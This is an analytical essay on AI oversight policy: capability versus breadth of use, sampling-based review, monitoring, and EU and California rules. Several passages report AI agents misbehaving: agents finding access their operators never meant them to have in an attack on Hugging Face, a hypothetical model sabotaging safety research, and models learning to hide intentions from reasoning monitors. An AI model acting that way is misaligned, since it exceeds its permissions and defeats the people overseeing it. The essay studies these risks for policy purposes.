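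Commercial use of AI and AI capability have both been growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from Benjamin Todd's newsletter, estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability. Better models may have attracted the extra customers, but revenue also pays for the computing needed to build better models. Revenue growth has also sped up partly because Anthropic, which has been growing faster than OpenAI, makes up a rising share of the total.

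When a more capable model leads to wider use, comparing the effects of capability and use separately can be misleading. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week and one in 1,000 causes an incident. The company buys a new model that halves the incident rate, and its staff respond by giving the agents four times as much work.

| | Actions | Incident rate | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
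| Old model | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| New model, same amount of work | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| New model, four times the work | 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 20 |

If staff expanded the work only because of the new model, buying the model doubled the number of incidents, though an analyst could say that capability halved the number and wider use quadrupled it. Statisticians would call use a mediator, because capability has part of its effect through use, and an analysis that holds use constant leaves out that part.

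The right comparison depends on the decision. A manager deciding whether to buy the model needs to know that incidents will double. Once the model is in use, the manager needs to know that returning to the old amount of work would cut incidents from 20 to 5. Limiting use can therefore reduce incidents even when capability caused the growth.

### How could anyone separate the two?

Researchers could measure how fast use grows between model releases. Suppose actions grow by 6% in an ordinary month and 30% in a month with a new model, and there are three releases a year. Actions then grow about 3.7-fold over the year (1.06⁹ × 1.3³). Without the releases they would have roughly doubled (1.06¹²), so new models contribute a further factor of about 1.8.

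This method would understate the effect of capability if people took months to adopt each model, as they did at the company in He and colleagues' study. It would overstate the effect if suppliers added tools or cut prices when they released a model. A price cut between releases would be useful evidence, because use could change while the model stayed the same.

A supplier could also give a new model to a random tenth of its business customers for three months. If those customers' agents took twice as many actions as before, while other customers' agents took 25% more, the new model would account for a 1.6-fold increase (2 ÷ 1.25). The supplier could compare review hours and incidents in the same way. Random selection matters because the customers a supplier trusts with early access are probably better than average at overseeing agents.

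Google did almost the opposite in October 2026, when it restricted free Gemini accounts to a weaker model. Its records could show how much people's use fell when the model became less capable. They would be harder to interpret than the results of a randomised trial, because the people who cared most about the stronger models may have started paying for them.

### One attacker may be enough

Slow adoption gives a hospital time to test a diagnostic model, but it doesn't delay a criminal who wants to attack the hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy, accept in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their view of misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

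Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Those attacks took very few people but did a lot of damage, partly because many people relied on the sites. The number of people who use AI to attack would likewise be a poor guide to how many people an attack could harm.

Defenders often have to wait for their organisations to adopt new tools. An attacker could try a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital might need a year to buy an AI security tool and train staff to use it. In that case, faster adoption by hospitals would reduce expected harm. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk.

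They are more optimistic about defence in general, because automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws for years, and defenders have benefited most. Anyone could use the tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems. This is a reasonable precedent for organisations that can fix flaws quickly. It is less reassuring for projects like curl, whose maintainers struggled to keep up even with reports from people trying to help.

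Although one attacker can be enough, the number of people with access to a model affects the risk. If one person in ten million would use a model for a serious attack, a billion users would include about 100 such people, while a group of 1,000 would have a one-in-10,000 chance of including any. But restricting access may not work for long. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

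### Models that stay inside the laboratory

AI companies can also use a powerful model themselves before anyone else has it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of the effects of such use. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

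The main measurement was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that without AI's contribution, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

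Other analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR is also unsure how well the estimate applies to broader work, because it comes from tests with clear answers.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could still fit steady progress with one sudden jump. The acceleration in AI progress became clear when METR included unreleased models, so anyone who follows only public releases could be slow to notice a change in pace.

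The effect on individual researchers may be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each used to provide half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

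(½ × 3) + ½ = 2

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of algorithmic improvement depends equally on labour and experiment compute:

rate = k × √(L × E)

Here L is labour, E is experiment compute and k is a constant. If E is fixed, tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour. A smaller speed-up in algorithms would require less, and Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions, and people's impressions of their own productivity are often unreliable.

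This use is narrow only in its number of adopters, because a single company's agents may take an enormous number of actions, many of them unchecked. METR's findings therefore don't show that breadth is unimportant. If AI lets each researcher do ten days' work in a day, colleagues have far more to check, just as programmers did at the company that doubled its output.

Internal use can also affect people outside the company. If a model sabotaged the safety research on its successor, every customer of that successor could be affected. But METR measured the speed of progress, not the probability of such an event. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

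### When one rare event outweighs thousands of incidents

A hypothetical payments company uses agents to handle a million refunds a year. Staff check 5% of them, spending 3 minutes on each, and take 30 minutes to correct each wrong refund. Another agent updates the company's payment software 50 times a year, and an engineer spends an hour checking each update.

| | Refunds | Software updates |
|---|---|---|
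| Actions per year | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Chance of failure per action | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost per failure | $40 | $500 million |
| Staff hours per year | 5,000 | 50 |
| Expected harm per year | $200,000 | $2.5 million |

Refunds take 99% of the staff hours but cause only about 7% of the expected harm. The company would find little sign of this in its records, because over ten years it would probably see about 50,000 wrong refunds and would have a 95% chance of seeing no failed updates.

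Ten years without a failure wouldn't prove that the updates were safe either. After n independent attempts without a failure, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the record is about 3 ÷ n. After 500 successful updates, that limit is 0.6%, or 60 times the rate in the table, and the expected harm could be as high as $150 million a year. The updates remain the larger source of expected harm as long as their failure rate is above 1 in 125,000. To show from experience alone that the rate is lower, the company would need about 375,000 updates without a failure, which would take 7,500 years.

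In this example, doubling refunds would add $200,000 to expected harm, while doubling updates would add $2.5 million. A more capable agent that made larger changes could also add $2.5 million if each failure cost twice as much, so the example doesn't necessarily favour the capability argument. Wider use is dangerous when it means more of the few actions that could cause a disaster.

### Does the capability argument hold up?

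One reply is that even a very capable model needs access and permissions to cause harm. This is true of many accidents inside a firm. If the payments company stopped its agent from installing updates, the agent could not cause an outage that way, however capable it was. The reply is also partly true of biological attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information.

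The reply is much weaker for cyberattacks. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer can let it do anything without anyone else's permission. A capable agent may also find access that its operators never meant it to have, as the agents in the July incident did. Restricting access therefore helps where a responsible person controls it, but capability still matters.

The other reply is that estimates of severe risks, both alarming and reassuring, rest on very little data. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a risk of takeover from 7% to 75%, depending on how much effort goes into preventing it. Even the scale in Greenblatt's earlier post is hard to apply. Progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, but Cotra thinks its researchers may be working ten times as fast. Greenblatt's table would put the company's risk either below 0.25% or at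 about 5%, depending on which of these figures someone treated as the speed-up in AI research.

Such estimates are too uncertain to show that capability adds more expected harm than breadth, but a lack of data is no reason to treat the risk as zero. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also said the report's argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. By November, METR thought such an acceleration was probably under way.

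## Where should oversight effort go?

Regulators and managers have to decide what to check before anyone knows whether capability or wider use causes more harm. Larger models, more users and new sensitive uses can trigger existing laws, but none of the main legal triggers is based on how many actions agents take. Firms can fill part of that gap cheaply by checking random samples, as long as people still approve the few irreversible actions in advance.

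### What can a law count?

Lawmakers can attach duties to a model, its reach, the purpose it serves or the tools it calls. The European Union has rules of all four kinds, though some are weak and others don't apply yet.

| What the rule applies to | Example | Status in December 2026 | Growth that triggers it | Growth that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10²⁵ operations in training (AI Act) | In force | Larger training runs | More users, actions or tools for the same model |
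| Reach | 45 million monthly users in the EU (Digital Services Act) | ChatGPT designated; extra duties apply by January 2027 | More users | More actions per user |
| Use | Human oversight of high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 14) | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | New uses in listed areas | More use of the same system; general office agents |
| Tools | Contracts between suppliers of high-risk systems and toolmakers (AI Act) | Postponed with the other high-risk rules | New tools in high-risk systems | New tools for all other agents |

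Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate this number in advance. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, they must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when they expect a model to cross the threshold. The rule can therefore take effect before anyone uses the model.

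But computing power is only a stand-in for capability. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, in three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the operations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ operations in September 2026.

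The duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also depend on the developer. As passed, the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Gardhouse and colleagues think this avoids some of the difficulty of classifying systems by risk, but warn that smaller companies can also build or use highly capable agents.

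Models that stay inside the laboratory are a harder case, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That could exclude the internal model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued over the attack on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A court can examine an internal test no matter how few people used the model, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

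### Does counting users capture wider use?

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the computing threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of registered end-users and the tools the model can access. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test has the same weakness as an adoption survey, because each business counts once however many agents it runs.

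The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, has a firmer trigger for additional duties. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" because OpenAI had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and public security.

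*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT's search function in the EU at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. But many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and it isn't clear how far the new duties cover them. OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which might include the chat function. The designation will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI, so they may learn more about how people use the service.

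User numbers are a sensible guide to harms that spread through an audience, such as false information before an election, but a poor guide to harms caused by agents. A supplier with 5,000 business customers in the EU would be below both the 10,000 and the 45 million thresholds, whether its customers' agents made one million payments a day or ten million.

An AI system's reach now also affects who enforces the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives the European Commission enforcement powers over AI systems that are very large platforms or search engines, or are built into one. The amendment justifies this by citing their reach, impact and potential for large social harms.

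### Rules for uses and tools

Most of the AI Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Of the four approaches, the Act comes closest to putting effort where mistakes do the most harm.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. But this duty doesn't apply yet. The 2026 amendment delayed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

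Under the amendment, a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can also keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment system could therefore go from one employer in November 2027 to a thousand two years later, and the new duties would apply to none of them.

Once Article 14 applies, it will mostly bind suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that suppliers must specify oversight measures, but the Act doesn't clearly require the organisations that use the system to carry them out. Those organisations must still monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 14 also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but a reviewer with 400 items in the queue can be aware of the bias and still approve them too quickly.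 *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

It can also be unclear which uses count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 AI uses in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%. They give the example of a legal agent that analyses leases. If a lease ends up in court, the agent may be doing something close to evaluating evidence for a judge, which could make the agent high-risk even though nobody has changed it.

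The AI Act covers toolmakers less directly. A company that builds a tool for agents is often neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act, so the Act relies mainly on the company's contracts with suppliers of high-risk systems. The AI Office may draft voluntary template terms for these contracts. Britain's trial of tracking payment tools, described earlier, at least shows that a regulator can count tools before it has rules for them.

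Ordinary law covers some of the gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A firm that connects an agent to its refund system probably can't blame the agent either. Responsibility is harder to settle when several companies' agents and tools contribute to a loss. The technical standards for connecting agents can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. The paper proposes its own registry as a remedy, so it may overstate this problem.

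The invented company with 200 agents might not trigger any of the four kinds of rule. Its unreviewed actions rose more than sixfold in a year, but its legal duties would have stayed the same because it trained no model, remained a single business user and kept its agents on ordinary office work.

### Which actions should people check first?

A firm with too few reviewers can rank its tasks by the harm that a minute of checking is likely to prevent:

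value of a minute = (p × s) ÷ t

Here p is the probability that an action is wrong, s is how severe the error would be and t is the time a check takes. Reviewers start with the task with the highest value and work down the list until they run out of time.

Suppose an office has ten hours of reviewers' time a day for three tasks.

| Task | Actions per day | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Minutes per check | Harm prevented per minute |
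|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payments | 100 | 0.5% | $4,000 | 2 | $10 |
| Contract changes | 60 | 2% | $5,000 | 20 | $5 |
| Refund emails | 2,000 | 1% | $40 | 1 | $0.40 |

Checking everything would take almost 57 hours. If the office has only ten, it should check all 100 payments, which takes 200 minutes, and spend the other 400 minutes checking 20 contract changes. This would prevent $4,000 of expected harm a day. Spending all ten hours on refund emails, which make up 93% of the actions, would prevent $240.

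The average contract change carries five times as much expected harm as a payment ($100 against $20) but takes ten times as long to check. If reviewers began with the contracts because they looked more dangerous, they would have time to check 30 and would prevent only $3,000 of expected harm.

If the number of refund emails doubled, checking everything would take another 33 hours a day, but the best use of the ten available hours wouldn't change. More low-risk work can therefore greatly increase the oversight burden without changing where effort should go.

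The ranking assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 90% of bad payments but only 40% of bad contract changes, a minute of review is worth $9 on payments and $2 on contracts. The order stays the same here, but it could change in other cases.

The ranking also depends on error rates that can change without anyone noticing. If a software update raised the error rate for refund emails to 30%, a minute spent checking them would prevent $12 of harm, and they should move to the top of the list. But nobody in this office reads refund emails, so the office might learn about the change only from customer complaints. It should set aside some time to check a few randomly chosen actions of every kind.

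### How many checks are enough?

The work of approving every action grows in proportion to the number of actions. A random sample can stay the same size, because how much it reveals about the error rate depends almost entirely on how many actions people check and hardly at all on how many there were. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen actions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

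When p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 30,000, this chance is about 5%. Reviewers who find no errors in 30,000 actions can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. This is the rule of three, the same 3 ÷ n limit that applied to the payments company's software updates.

At a minute each, 30,000 checks take 500 hours, whether the agents took a million actions or 100 million. Approving all 100 million would take nearly 1.7 million hours.

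Sampling also makes the reviewer's job easier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains that people who approve an agent's actions while it works have to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get their own task done. They also have to keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. Someone who checks a sample afterwards has no task of their own waiting on the agent.

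A clean sample is weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If they catch only half of all errors, 30,000 clean checks support an error rate below 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Even if reviewers catch every error, finding one in the sample means the firm would need about 47,000 checks in total, with no further errors, to support the 1 in 10,000 limit.

A sample also describes only the mix of work it came from. Suppose a firm uses agents in fifty settings so different that results from one can't be used to estimate error rates in the others. To show that the error rate in each setting is below 1 in 10,000, the firm needs 30,000 checks per setting with no errors found, or 1.5 million altogether. At a minute per check, that is 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 or 13 people.

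A single sample across all fifty settings could hide a serious problem in one of them. A setting that accounts for 2% of the actions and has an error rate of 1 in 250 adds less than one error per 10,000 actions to the overall rate. The firm could meet its limit on average while that setting's error rate was 40 times the limit.

Variety of use can therefore matter more than volume. A firm that uses an agent 100 million times for one job needs 30,000 checks. A firm that uses agents a million times for each of fifty jobs needs 1.5 million checks, even though its agents take half as many actions.

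The total of 1.5 million checks is close to a worst case. If 45 of the 50 settings were low-risk enough to tolerate an error rate of 1 in 100, they would need only 300 clean checks each, and the total would fall to 163,500. But more capable models can raise it again. A new model may make different mistakes, so its users can't rely on samples from the old one. A firm that changes models three times a year might have to repeat the checks each time.

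### When a sample is not enough

Sampling shows how often agents make mistakes, but it doesn't stop the mistakes that nobody samples. This is acceptable for a wrong refund, which the firm can correct later, but not for deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. If agents take 500 irreversible actions a year and one of them is disastrous, staff who check 1% of the actions have a 99% chance of missing it. Even if they checked that action, they would be too late to prevent the harm.

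Sampling also reveals little about rare actions, such as the payments company's 50 software updates a year. People therefore need to check these actions in advance, or the firm has to stop agents from taking them.

If the invented company required approval only for its 480 or so irreversible actions a day, reviewing them at three minutes each would take 24 hours of work a day. If its other actions are similar enough for one sample of 30,000, checking that sample over 100 working days would add 15 hours a day. The total of 39 hours is less than the 50 the company spent before its agents multiplied. Checking every action would take 3,000 hours a day.

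But most of the 480 would be harmless emails, and approving them one after another could easily cause approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important points. The company could also make fewer actions irreversible, for example by holding emails for an hour before sending them or moving deleted files to a folder where staff can recover them.

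These measures have limits. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent's work can be undone only if there is a safe earlier state to return to, and that an emergency stop works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it. Both conditions may fail when agents handle unfamiliar situations.

### Automated monitoring and incident reports

Software can examine every action and refer only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose 60 of the company's 60,000 daily actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 1,256 alerts a day, of which only 57, or about one in 22, would be real. Reviewing all the alerts would take 63 hours, compared with 3,000 hours to check every action. Monitoring therefore reduces the oversight work per action, but if the company's agents took twice as many actions, the number of alerts and the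 time needed to review them would still double.

The main objection to automated monitoring is that nobody sees what the monitor misses. A monitor built on a similar model may have the same blind spots as the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who found that reading a model's written reasoning helps catch misbehaviour, but that the model can learn to hide its intentions if developers also use the monitor's verdicts to train it. Automated monitoring therefore still needs people to check a random sample of the actions the monitor cleared, so that the firm can measure how much the monitor misses.

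Some safeguards depend less on a monitor's judgement. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, confines each agent to a sealed environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Such a barrier could have helped in the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use.

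European rules don't yet require such monitoring. The code of practice for general-purpose models mentions incident monitoring tools as a possible safeguard, but each developer decides whether they are suitable. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have continuing access to information about how agents behave, because reports written before a product goes on sale soon go out of date. This seems right for agents, since customers can add tools at any time after the report is finished.

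Incident reporting takes less effort than monitoring because the work grows with the number of serious failures rather than the number of actions. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems and the most capable models to report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to the system or model.

With agents, that link may be the hardest thing to establish. If an agent pays a criminal, the cause could be the model, the payment tool, the customer's settings or a misleading message from another agent, and four different companies may hold the records. A supplier that can't prove its system was responsible may not have to report the incident. Requiring suppliers to report suspected links would produce more reports, including some false ones that regulators would have to identify.

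Incident counts are also hard to interpret without a measure of use. A rise from 100 incidents to 300 could mean that agents had become more dangerous or that people were using them three times as much. American officials could calculate traffic deaths per mile because they had estimates of how far people drove. For AI, regulators would need companies to report the number of consequential actions agents take along with the number of incidents.

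### Preparing for failures that get through

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should put much more effort into resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their 2026 essay proposes AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who find flaws in those systems, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials.

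They prefer resilience to restricting access to powerful models, which relies on a single barrier. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier could fail everywhere at once. Resilience also works even if we don't know whether capability or wider use is the greater danger. A hospital that has tested its backups can recover from an attack by one very capable agent, a thousand weaker ones or a person with no AI at all.

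The main objection to relying on resilience is that many organisations have to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they often don't. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they say the US federal government isn't known for doing these well. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good advice, but a poorly defended hospital remains at risk in the meantime.

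Some forms of resilience also create oversight work. Rewards for finding flaws help only if someone has time to read the reports, and curl's maintainers ended their rewards after AI made worthless reports easy to write. A government that pays people to find flaws in hospital software should also pay people to assess and fix those flaws.

### How much can regulators check?

Regulators, like firms, are short of reviewers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. They work across six units, only two of which deal with rules for agents. If all 125 spent eight hours a day on three-minute checks, they could review 20,000 actions daily, a third of what the invented company's agents take.

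The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. METR had about 30 staff for the much narrower job of evaluating the risks of agents built on the most advanced models.

Hiring is difficult because the AI Office pays so much less than other employers, according to the same comparison by Gardhouse and colleagues.

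| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office (senior roles) | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute (senior roles) | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices (senior roles) | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

No regulator can match the AI companies' salaries, but the UK institute's higher pay shows that a public body can offer more than the AI Office does. Oversight also requires money for computing. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days at OpenAI, enough to pay four to eight senior technical staff at the AI Office for a year. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but the AI Act gives no clear guidance on how the AI Office should get the computing it needs.

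The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and called for "adequate human, financial and technical resources", but it set no staff number or budget and left funding to the normal budget process. The amendment also gives the office up to four months to tell national authorities whether it will act on a request. If AI use grew fourfold a year, as the number of tokens processed by Google's models recently has, it would rise by nearly 60% in those four months.

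National authorities are at an earlier stage. Their enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report (2026), enforcement can start in practice only once member states have set up the authorities. A 2025 draft of Germany's law proposed 100 full-time staff for its national body, which would also have to run a testing programme and an advice service for companies.

With these numbers, regulators can do more by inspecting how firms check their agents than by checking the agents themselves. They could require a firm to list its irreversible actions, say who approves them, and report its sample sizes and error rates for each setting. Inspectors could then repeat a few hundred randomly chosen checks. If 5% of the actions a firm had passed as correct were wrong, 300 repeated checks would almost certainly reveal it.
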